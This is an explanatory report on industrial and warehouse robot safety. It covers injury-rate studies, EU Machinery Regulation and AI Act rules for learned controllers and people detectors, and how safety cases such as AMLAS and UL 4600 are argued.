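For example, suppose 2% of a zone's jobs were in car making and 5% in plastics, and those industries nationally had 50 and 8 robots per 1,000 workers, respectively. If the zone's other industries had none, its exposure would be 0.02 × 50 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.4 robots per 1,000 workers. "Exposure" in this study therefore means the estimated number of robots per 1,000 workers, not their hours of operation.

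The model compares each zone with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. Injuries could still rise for reasons unrelated to the robots, for example if a booming car plant bought robots and hired inexperienced workers in the same year. Gihleb and colleagues therefore predicted American adoption from the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries, which should reflect better technology more than local American conditions. They also found that robot adoption after 2005 did not predict changes in injury rates between 1996 and 2001, which makes it less likely that the zones' injury rates were already following different trends.

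The table gives the estimated effect of 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers, which is one standard deviation of exposure.

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers a year | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 |
| Injuries leading to days away, restricted work or a job transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 |
| Injuries leading to days away | 2.15 | +0.13 (not statistically significant) |

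The actual increase over the period was much smaller, from 1.34 to 1.71 robots per 1,000 workers. Gihleb and colleagues calculate that this increase prevented about 0.33 injuries per 100 workers, or roughly 5% of the average rate. The effect was concentrated in manufacturing, where most robots are, and the share of people in very physical jobs also fell. Both findings support the idea that robots took over some of the harmful work.

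Whether the remaining workers became safer is less clear. Injury rates account for changes in the size of the workforce, but if a factory replaces its most dangerous jobs with robots, its rate falls even when every other job is as risky as before. The study also found no reduction in injuries that kept people off work, although it cites doubts about how reliably employers report these. Its German data, which follow individuals over time, show a 5% decline in disability for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots.

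The Korea Times' *Robots can reduce workplace injuries by 8%* (2023) reports on a Bank of Korea study in which cases of permanent disability fell by 16.9%, about twice the reduction in injuries overall. Kim Hye-jin, who wrote the study, explains that companies usually use robots for dangerous work such as welding and heavy lifting. Asia Business Daily's *As Industrial Robot Adoption Increases... Industrial Accidents Decrease, Health Conditions Improve* notes that accidents can still happen during installation, repair and inspection. Both the American and Korean studies found that total injuries fell with robot adoption, but they differ on whether the more serious ones did.

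### Faster work in robotic warehouses

Warehouse robots can contribute to injuries without touching anyone. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots spare workers much of the walking and heavy lifting, but the workers pick items by hand at a faster pace. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, summarised in Carrier Management (2020), reported that workers had to handle about 100 items an hour at traditional sites, compared with up to 400 at robotic ones. Over a ten-hour shift, that would mean up to 4,000 similar movements instead of about 1,000.

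*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) associates warehouse robotics with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data cover more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries here are those that make someone miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties.

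The researchers used a triple-difference design because a simple comparison of robotic and traditional warehouses would mix the effect of the robots with every other difference between the buildings. This design measures how the gap between the two groups changes as conditions change, and uses a third comparison to remove changes that would have happened without robots. Seasonal peaks are informative because the warehouse has the same robots but more orders. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that non-severe injuries at robotic sites rose especially around Prime Day and the winter holidays, which suggests that the pace of work contributed. In online posts, workers at these sites described the job as less exhausting but more repetitive, with targets sometimes two to three times as high. People who post online may not be typical, but their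 accounts fit the injury data.

Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on the ratio of severe to non-severe injuries before they were introduced. If a traditional warehouse has three severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers a year, applying the study's percentages gives 1.8 severe and 5.3 non-severe injuries, so the total rises from 6 to 7.1. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been at least 1.9 times as common as non-severe ones.

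Definitions also explain part of a public dispute about Amazon. Reveal's investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found higher injury rates at robotic sites in each of the four years to 2019. Reveal's "serious" injuries include those that led only to job restrictions, many of which Ravindran and colleagues would call non-severe. Amazon replied that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries than its other sites, and 18% fewer that caused time away from work (Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure* (2023)). The second figure is compatible with Ravindran and colleagues' findings, but the first is in the opposite direction. Amazon's figures are for a later year and compare the sites directly, so differences in goods or buildings could account for some of the gap between sites.

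The severity pattern in these warehouses is also the reverse of the one Gihleb and colleagues found, in which less serious injuries fell. A plausible explanation is that a factory robot often takes over the repetitive task, whereas a warehouse robot gives a person more of it to do.

### The missing robot-hours

Records of robot accidents almost always lack exposure data, so they rarely yield injury rates. Layne found seven to nine US deaths in nearly every five-year period, while worldwide robot installations grew from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. The risk per robot may well have fallen, but worldwide installations are a poor guide to how many robots American factories were running, or for how many hours.

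Claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. They could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers. A fall in the number of insured workers would also have reduced claims, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic.

Even a count of robots would only partly solve the problem. A robot that runs three shifts a day counts the same as one that runs for an hour, and neither the number of robots nor their running hours measures how often people come within reach. Without knowing how much time people spend near robots, it is also hard to judge how dangerous maintenance is. Suppose 60% of deaths happen during maintenance. If maintenance takes up 5% of the time people spend near robots, an hour of it is about 28 times as deadly as an hour of other work. If it takes up 20%, an hour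 of it is 6 times as deadly. The records are enough to show that maintenance needs attention, but not which of these ratios is closer to the truth.

The records contain even less about software. In 2019 NIOSH complained that there were no standard codes for robot injuries (Claims Journal, 2019), although the Japanese list already includes "industrial robot" as a cause category. Layne recorded the type of robot and whether it was mobile, and judged that most were traditional industrial machines. The Ohio accounts are one to three sentences long. Neither study recorded whether a controller was learned, so neither can show whether learned controllers make robots safer or more dangerous.

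A worker in South Korea died after a robot lifted them with its gripper, apparently having registered them as a box, according to Asia Business Daily. This description could fit either an error by a trained vision network or a simple sensor that detects only that something is in the way. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number after an injury. For a learned controller, investigators would also need the software version and the sensor data, since two arms of the same model can run different networks.

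## What does the law require when the controller is learned?

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require some of the records that accident investigators now lack. A new machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software. The regulation also adds rules for machines that learn, and requires an outside body to assess some of them, depending mainly on what the learned part does. A network that only chooses grasps does not need outside assessment, but one that decides when to stop the arm for a person probably does.

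### Which learned systems need an outside assessment?

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts, and neither part mentions industrial robots as such.

Part A lists six categories of product for which the manufacturer must always use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Four of the categories are older technology, such as vehicle lifts. The other two, items 5 and 6, concern machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Item 6 covers such systems when they are embedded in a machine and not sold separately. A learned system therefore falls under Part A only if it both performs a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour.

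A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one of four further conditions:

- no harmonised standards cover the relevant requirements;
- similar serious accidents keep happening;
- manufacturers keep misapplying the standards;
- existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for the new technology.

Learned safety systems can qualify for Part A without any accident record, because they lack harmonised standards and their risks are hard to assess. The Commission can later move a category to the less strict Part B, for example once standards exist.

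The manufacturer has three routes through a Part A assessment. In a type-examination, the notified body examines a design, and the manufacturer must then build every unit to match it. Under full quality assurance, the body assesses the manufacturer's quality system instead. Unit verification covers a single machine, which may suit an integrator who builds one unusual cell. Type-examination certificates last at most five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

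Part B includes many saws and presses, logic units for safety functions, and protective devices that detect people. A manufacturer can assess these products itself only if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the industry association EUnited asked what would happen if the standards were late, and the Commission replied that manufacturers could not legally avoid third-party assessment. Late standards would therefore affect makers of conventional light curtains too, although certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire.

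### The castings cell with and without a light curtain

In the castings cell as described so far, the network chooses grasps, and the light curtain, logic unit and brakes stop the arm. The network does not perform a safety function, so the integrator can assess the cell without a notified body. The makers of the light curtain and logic unit have to meet the Part B rules before they sell these parts to the integrator.

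This result depends on the containment argument. Suppose the integrator fits a weaker fence to save money, reasoning that the network almost never drops a casting. Protection against flying castings would then depend partly on a reliable grip. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk, so the network would arguably perform a safety function even though its code is unchanged.

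In a second version of the cell, a camera and another network replace the light curtain. The network detects people and triggers the stop, which is a safety function, so a notified body must assess it if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. Item 5 applies if a sensor company sells the detector as a separate component, and item 6 if the integrator builds it into the cell.

Under item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, as the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery confirms. Its certificate for the detector therefore does not cover the rest of the cell. The integrator remains responsible for that, including whether the arm can stop within the distance the detector allows.

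### What must the control system do?

Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, and its section 1.2.1 covers control systems. Three duties apply specifically to control systems that have self-evolving behaviour or logic and are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy.

The first requirement is that they must not cause the machine to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". The integrator can enforce the movement space in the castings cell with a hard stop on the base joint and a safety-rated limit on reach. The task is harder to enforce. If a worker drops a glove into the bin and the arm picks it up, the arm has arguably gone beyond its task without leaving its movement space. A physical barrier cannot prevent this, so the integrator would have to add a check on what the gripper is about to pick up, or define the task broadly enough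 to include foreign objects.

Second, software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must arrange for this data to be kept for a year. The text does not specify how detailed the data must be. A camera running at 30 frames a second for 4,000 hours a year produces 432 million frames, and the people detector makes a decision on each. Recording only the stops would take little storage but would omit the most important cases, in which the detector missed someone. The records exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so researchers who study accidents will not automatically receive them.

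Third, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The regulation does not specify who should be able to do this or how. One obvious method is to restore an earlier version of the network. Retraining takes longer and may introduce new errors.

The recording duty concerns safety systems, but the duties to stay within the task and to remain correctable are not limited to safety functions. A grasping network that keeps learning in use would have to meet both, even though it does not need a notified body.

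Some rules apply to every control system, learned or not. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A people detector may therefore keep learning only within bounds that the manufacturer has shown to be safe. The manufacturer must also enable a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, and each version's record must stay available for five years after its upload.

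Another general rule is that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. If this rule is read literally, no trained people detector could meet it, because all of them make some errors. But where the state of the art cannot meet an objective, Annex III requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. An integrator who keeps the light curtain avoids this difficulty.

The regulation also covers jams, which are dangerous according to the injury records. If jams are likely despite precautions, the manufacturer must provide the protective devices and tools needed to clear them safely. An integrator who knows that the grasping network causes 1,000 jams a year would struggle to argue that they are unforeseeable.

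Retraining is subject to the rules on modification. The risk assessment has to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale, and hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. An unplanned change is a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard that can't be added without altering the safety control system. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. If a factory retrains the network for oily castings and the existing fence is still strong enough, the factory probably doesn't need a new assessment. But the retrained controller may be less reliable, so this legal threshold is a poor guide to how much retesting a new version needs.

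### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers frozen networks, whose weights no longer change after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that only a small subset of AI applications continue to learn while in use. If the term excludes frozen networks, Part A applies to very few products.

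Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* favours a broad reading, based on the system's capacity to adapt rather than when it learns. A frozen network can therefore count if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Certifiers such as Intertek would gain business from this reading, though that does not make it wrong.

The wording seems to fit a narrower reading better. Annex III refers to a learning phase and to the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe machines that can "learn to perform new actions". A frozen network does none of this. The broad reading would also mean that "self-evolving" adds little to "machine learning", because almost every trained network responds to new inputs.

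But the reasons for putting learned safety systems in Part A also apply to frozen networks. A frozen people detector can miss a worker crouching in an unusual position, and the methods for estimating how often this happens are just as uncertain. The table shows what depends on whether Part A covers frozen networks.

| Learned system | If it counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
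| Grasping network behind a conventional safety channel | No notified body, but the task, movement and correction duties apply | No notified body, and only the general rules apply |
| People detector sold as a separate component | Part A: always a notified body | Part B: a notified body unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |
| People detector built into the cell by the integrator | Part A: a notified body for the detector | Probably no notified body |

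For a detector sold separately, the answer makes little difference now, because without suitable harmonised standards the manufacturer needs a notified body under either reading. It matters most for a built-in detector. Part B has no item for embedded systems, so under the narrow reading an integrator who trains a detector in-house could avoid the scrutiny that a specialist sensor company faces. The best practical argument for the broad reading is that this outcome would be strange.

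The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, which could settle the matter in practice. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four draft chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on the security of control systems. The draft on AI-based safety functions was not among them because the editorial group had not fully agreed on it. The finished guide will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Until then, the maker of a frozen people detector takes a legal risk by not involving a notified body.

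### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest product rules are for "high-risk" systems, and under the original text these rules would have applied directly to machinery. The maker of a learned people detector would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and machinery law.

Before the high-risk rules took effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, including the one that classifies a system as high-risk. The detailed requirements have to come from the law on the product itself.

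The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own high-risk rules take effect for products in Section A. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents.

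In the meantime, a high-risk system that complies with harmonised standards under the AI Act is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems. This may not help much at first, because the AI Act's standards are late too. They are also general, whereas Part B calls for standards specific to the product category, so the maker of a people detector will probably still need a notified body.

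EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should now need one conformity assessment instead of two. It stresses that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them. Whether protection stays the same will depend on delegated acts that the Commission has not yet adopted.

### How many machines will this affect?

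The UK government expects few machines to qualify as high-risk. British officials had to assess the Omnibus because the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework. Their memorandum, in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), sets out two conditions for high-risk status, both of which must be met. The AI must be a safety component, meaning it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks, or its failure could endanger people or property. The product must also belong to a category in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, including the Part B categories, where manufacturers can avoid third-party assessment by following standards.

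The grasping network fails this test because the castings cell is not in Annex I. The Omnibus also clarifies that AI intended only for automation, convenience or better performance does not perform a safety function. The people detector would normally pass, subject to the uncertainty about built-in frozen networks.

The British estimate is based on discussions with businesses and other stakeholders, not on a count of products, but it is consistent with evidence from the standards bodies. At the April 2025 meeting, their representative told the European Commission that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be used in many machines. He knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, even though the Commission had asked for standards on AI safety features that January. Manufacturers may also be avoiding learned safety functions because there is no standard for building them.

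The Department for the Economy says that industry received the Omnibus well, and that the main concern of businesses at two meetings in Belfast had been the complexity of complying with both laws. Companies have an interest in fewer procedures, but avoiding two assessments of the same detector is a reasonable aim.

Before the Omnibus existed, trade union representatives raised more practical questions in the Commission's expert group. The European Trade Union Confederation asked what the Commission would do if legal disputes continued to delay harmonised standards, and the Commission declined to comment. The unions' research institute, ETUI, pointed out that some protective devices had required workers to wear special "detectable" clothing, and asked whether other systems would detect people by different means. The same question applies to learned detectors, because a network trained mostly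 on pictures of people in high-visibility vests may be worse at detecting a visitor without one.

Because few products count as high-risk, the new reporting duties will also produce limited data. Reports of serious incidents should eventually include failures of learned people detectors. But if a grasping network that is not a high-risk system causes a jam, and someone dies clearing it, the death need not be reported under these duties. Accident data may therefore continue to omit most learned controllers in factories.

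### Technical guidance on learned safety functions

A notified body needs some basis for judging a learned people detector. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, classifies AI by whether it is used inside or outside a safety function, and by whether it is fully segregated from that function or can affect it indirectly. The grasping network may not be fully segregated, because any jams it causes make workers rely on the light curtain more often.

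The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and engineers can identify ones that give enough assurance. No known set of methods is enough for Class III. A small network whose every output engineers can check might be Class I, but a deep network that recognises people is at best likely to be Class II. Its developer would have to show that the additional methods work for that network in its operating domain.

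TR 5469 contains no requirements, so manufacturers cannot comply with it as they do with ISO 13849. ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to provide requirements and examples, but it was still a draft in 2025. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, was also under revision that year. Its second edition, from 2010, advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above, but gives little guidance on assessing a trained detector. Neither TR 5469 nor TS 22440 gives a presumption of conformity in Europe unless the EU adopts and lists a corresponding standard.

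### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of Part A. OSHA's machine-guarding rules do not distinguish between learned and programmed controllers, and neither a robot nor its people detector needs federal approval before sale. The employer has to judge whether the detector protects workers well enough, usually knowing less about the training data than the manufacturer does. Manufacturers still have a reason to obtain an independent assessment, because they could be sued.

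China has concentrated on planning which standards to write. In 2026 it published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. The system sets out the standards needed, including those on safety, and how they fit together. It does not itself make third-party assessment compulsory. China issues both mandatory and voluntary national standards, so the legal effect will depend on which kind the government chooses for each subject.

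## How is a safety case for a learned controller argued?

A notified body that examines a learned people detector has no harmonised standard to check it against, so it has to judge the developer's own argument. A longer checklist would not solve the problem, as Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. Standards list the measures required for programmed safety software at each safety integrity level (SIL), but nobody knows which measures would be equally effective for a trained network. The numerical targets are also hard to reach. SIL 4, the strictest level, allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, whereas networks for common classification tasks get between one input in ten and one in 1,000 wrong. Machinery standards stop at SIL 3, which is ten times less strict, but most of these networks cannot meet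 that either. Adler and Klaes therefore want developers to choose measures case by case and argue that they suffice.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the fence stops any casting the arm can throw". Evidence is a record that helps show whether the claim is true, such as an impact test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the testers used the heaviest casting at the arm's top speed, so no casting in normal use will hit harder. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proof, such as "nobody will introduce a heavier casting".

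A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a casting that has already broken through the fence. An undercutting defeater removes the grounds for believing a claim that may still be true. For example, the testers may have struck only the middle of a panel, not the weaker joint between two panels.

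Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, claims are "goals" and items of evidence are "solutions". A "strategy" explains how lower goals support a higher one, and context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, has fewer symbols. Adelard's templates add a "side claim" to justify each step. If an integrator divides "the cell is safe" into one claim per hazard, the side claim is that the list of hazards is complete.

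The content of a safety case matters more than its notation. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that a GSN diagram does little to help readers judge whether the evidence is good enough, and that developers sometimes draw it only after making their decisions. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends separating the risk argument, which explains how hazards arise and what controls them, from the reasons for trusting it, such as the competence of the test team. When developers mix the two, readers struggle to find the core of the case.

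### AMLAS from requirement to deployment

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a trained component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages, each with a GSN template for the developer to fill in. The paper's example is a network that detects stop signs in images from a car's camera.

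In the scoping stage, safety engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out what the component must do, whatever technology it uses. The network must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The stage produces these requirements and a description of the system and its surroundings. The 95% has to apply to each sign separately. Over all frames, a detector that misses every frame of one sign in 20 scores the same 95% as one that misses one frame in 20 of every sign, but it would send the car straight through a junction.

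**Requirements for the network.** Developers translate the requirements into measurable targets for training. In the example, the target is a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The network must keep this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Expert reviews or simulations provide evidence that the translation preserves the original meaning. That meaning could easily be lost, because a combined score can stay the same when one kind of error rises and another falls. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

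The developer has to show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the pictures came from Germany, so the developers had to remove signs that British roads do not have. Pictures of heavy rain were rare, so they added synthetic ones. The evidence is the data requirements and their justification, a log of how the team gathered and altered the pictures, and the results of checks on them. A separate team manages the pictures used for final verification.

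During training, the team logs its design choices and the reasons for them, and tests candidate networks on data not used to train them. If several pass, the team chooses the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. The log and test results become evidence for the safety case.

The verification stage tests the chosen network on pictures that its developers have not used. These deliberately include many hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Mathematical methods can sometimes add a proof for small disturbances. In an illustrative plot, the network's performance falls below 0.90 once fog exceeds a level of 0.5, so the argument holds only in thinner fog. The stage yields test results, any proofs, and a justification of the test data.

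**Deployment.** The car's small computer may need a compressed version of the network, which can be less accurate, so the team repeats the verification tests there. It also records its assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and plans how to detect when one fails. Monitoring can also reveal new hazards. Developers who applied AMLAS to a prostate cancer diagnosis system found hazardous conditions during use that their original analysis had missed.

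AMLAS covers only a component, so a developer still needs an argument for the whole machine. It is also designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error, with the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. Published applications of AMLAS include wildfire alerts and emergency braking for pedestrians. Chen and colleagues object that gathering the evidence takes a lot of mostly manual work.

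### How safe is safe enough?

Automated guided vehicles carry materials around factories without a driver, and conventional ones do not rely on AI to avoid people. A forklift driver is more flexible and can, for example, go ahead when a pedestrian waves the truck on. To do the same, a driverless vehicle would need a neural network to recognise the wave, and the dangerous error would be detecting a wave that nobody made.

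A safety case for this vehicle can combine two acceptance criteria. The first is a fixed limit of one false wave reported by the network in *N* cases, where the developer derives *N* from a comparison with human drivers. The second is that the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, as in the offshore regime, so the developer has to keep improving the network while the gains justify the cost. The second criterion is not enough alone, because a developer might do everything reasonable and still have a network that misreads one stop sign in 200, which is not good enough for a car. The fixed limit alone could leave faults that the developer could correct at little cost.

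The criteria need different evidence. Training records can show that the team tried sensible improvements until the gains levelled off, but showing that the network meets the limit takes tests on fresh, representative cases. The number of tests required grows quickly as the limit gets stricter. If the limit is one false wave in 10,000 and the developer accepts only a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly confirming it, the network must complete about 92,000 independent test cases without a false wave.

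### A safety case for the castings cell

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends stating the robot, gripper, sensors, workspace and object types to which a safety claim applies. For the castings cell with its light curtain, the top claim could be: "This arm, with this gripper, camera and network version, is acceptably safe for picking two types of dry, unpainted casting inside its fence, with trained workers at the opening." The integrator then divides this claim by hazard. The test figures below are invented.

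| Claim | Evidence | Does it depend on the network? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before a worker who enters can reach it | Measured stopping times, position of the light curtain, PFHD calculation | No |
| A thrown casting stays inside the fence | Impact tests on panels and joints at the arm's top speed | No |
| The arm cannot restart while someone clears a jam | Tests of the reset and power lock, observation of workers clearing jams | No |
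| Jams bring workers into the cell at most 1,000 times a year | Grasping tests | Yes |

The last claim matters because every entry to the cell relies on the stop and on workers locking off the power. At the cell's pace, the claim holds only if the network causes no more than one jam in 2,000 grasps. Following AMLAS, the integrator makes this limit a requirement for the network, checks that the training pictures cover both types of casting in all the usual positions, and asks people who did not train the network to prepare difficult but realistic bins.

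Suppose the arm then makes 20,000 grasps in 40 hours and jams four times. That is one jam in 5,000 grasps, but the result could be partly luck. If the jams are independent, the integrator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 2,200, which just meets the requirement. Five jams would have been too many to show that the arm meets it. The integrator should also ask whether an inexpensive change, such as a tool for freeing castings from outside the fence, would reduce the risk further.

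The assumption most likely to fail is that the castings will stay like those in the tests. If the supplier switched to oily castings, the factory's buyers would have no reason to see the change as a safety matter. Even one oily casting in the bin undercuts the safety argument before anything jams, because the tests didn't include oily castings.

A rise in jams would be evidence against the claim. At the tested rate, the cell should have about eight jams in a five-day week, while the yearly limit is equivalent to 20 a week. The integrator could write into the safety case that more than 20 jams in a week defeats the claim, and that the factory must then stop the arm and investigate. The factory can check the count against the light curtain's log, since workers may not report every jam.

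If a learned people detector replaced the light curtain, the first claim in the table would also depend on a network, and 20,000 trials would be far too few because a single miss could kill someone. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory-tested system that includes a neural safety monitor. The system keeps conventional scheduling and pre-taught motions and uses learned controllers only for the variable parts of the job, but its safety case would still have to show what protects a worker whom the monitor misses.

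### Whole products and updates

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies the safety case to an entire autonomous product. It requires a structured set of claims covering the product's design, testing, operation and maintenance, and gives long lists of points for the developer to consider. It does not set a test for the product to pass. "We're not standardizing the product," safety researcher Phil Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

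UL intends UL 4600 for fully autonomous systems that move, including machines in mines and on farms. It is therefore a poor fit for an arm bolted to a factory floor, though it suits an arm on a self-driving platform better. The first edition's prompts also limited its use in factories. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), they were written around light road vehicles, although many apply to other machines. The third edition added trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports.

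UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. The number of jams a week, with its limit of 20, is one, but castings picked per hour is not, because a slow cell can be safe. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to correct the machine or revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt. The safety case therefore has to remain in use after the product goes on sale.

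The safety case also needs an update when the network is retrained, even if every indicator looks normal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise ties evidence to one configuration. It proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0, where nothing supports a claim of trustworthiness, to T5, where a system stays trustworthy through controlled changes. The levels are meant for comparing systems and planning research, not for certification.

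### Are robotic foundation models ready for factories?

A robotic foundation model is a large network, trained on varied data, that users can adapt to new tasks or robots with little engineering. An integrator who bought one for the castings cell would find AMLAS hard to apply because another company chose the training data and may not share the records. Paterson and colleagues also wrote the method mainly for traditional networks such as image classifiers.

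In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) turned the needs of industry into 149 criteria in eleven groups and applied them to papers on 324 models that can handle objects. The criteria cover the models as well as the equipment and documentation around them. They had a language model, GPT-5.1, check each paper against one criterion at a time and answer "not met" unless the evidence was clear.

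The highest-scoring model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12%. The table shows results for seven of the groups.

| Group of criteria | Models meeting at least one | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 76% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking and evaluation | 75% | 9.9% |
| Data | 71% | 9.7% |
| Cost and integration | 7% | 0.8% |
| Working with people | 5% | 0.7% |
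| Real-time performance | 5% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3% | 0.3% |

The 3% in the last row represents 11 models. About 81% of the papers contained something relevant to reacting safely in real time, but only one model met that criterion. The pattern barely changed from year to year, so there was no more focus on safety in newer models than in older ones.

An expert checked 447 of the language model's decisions, covering three robot models, and agreed with 97% of them. But answering "not met" every time would have matched the expert 93% of the time, because the expert judged only 31 criteria met. The language model missed seven of those 31 and wrongly accepted eight others. Kube and colleagues call their scores cautious, but in this small sample the errors almost cancelled out.

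The scores also measure what the papers document rather than how the robots behave. A research paper has little reason to describe an emergency stop, and a fence protects workers regardless of which model controls the arm. The survey is therefore strong evidence that the papers lack most of what an integrator would need for a safety case, although it is only weak evidence that the models are dangerous.

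### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod aircraft

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft the crew could not reach. Haddon-Cave led the official review, which found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on it. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

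Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and author of *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. A regulator who reads only their argument may come to think the same way. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that avoiding this bias in a safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible. But Ladkin (2014), in an online discussion of Leveson's point, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias.

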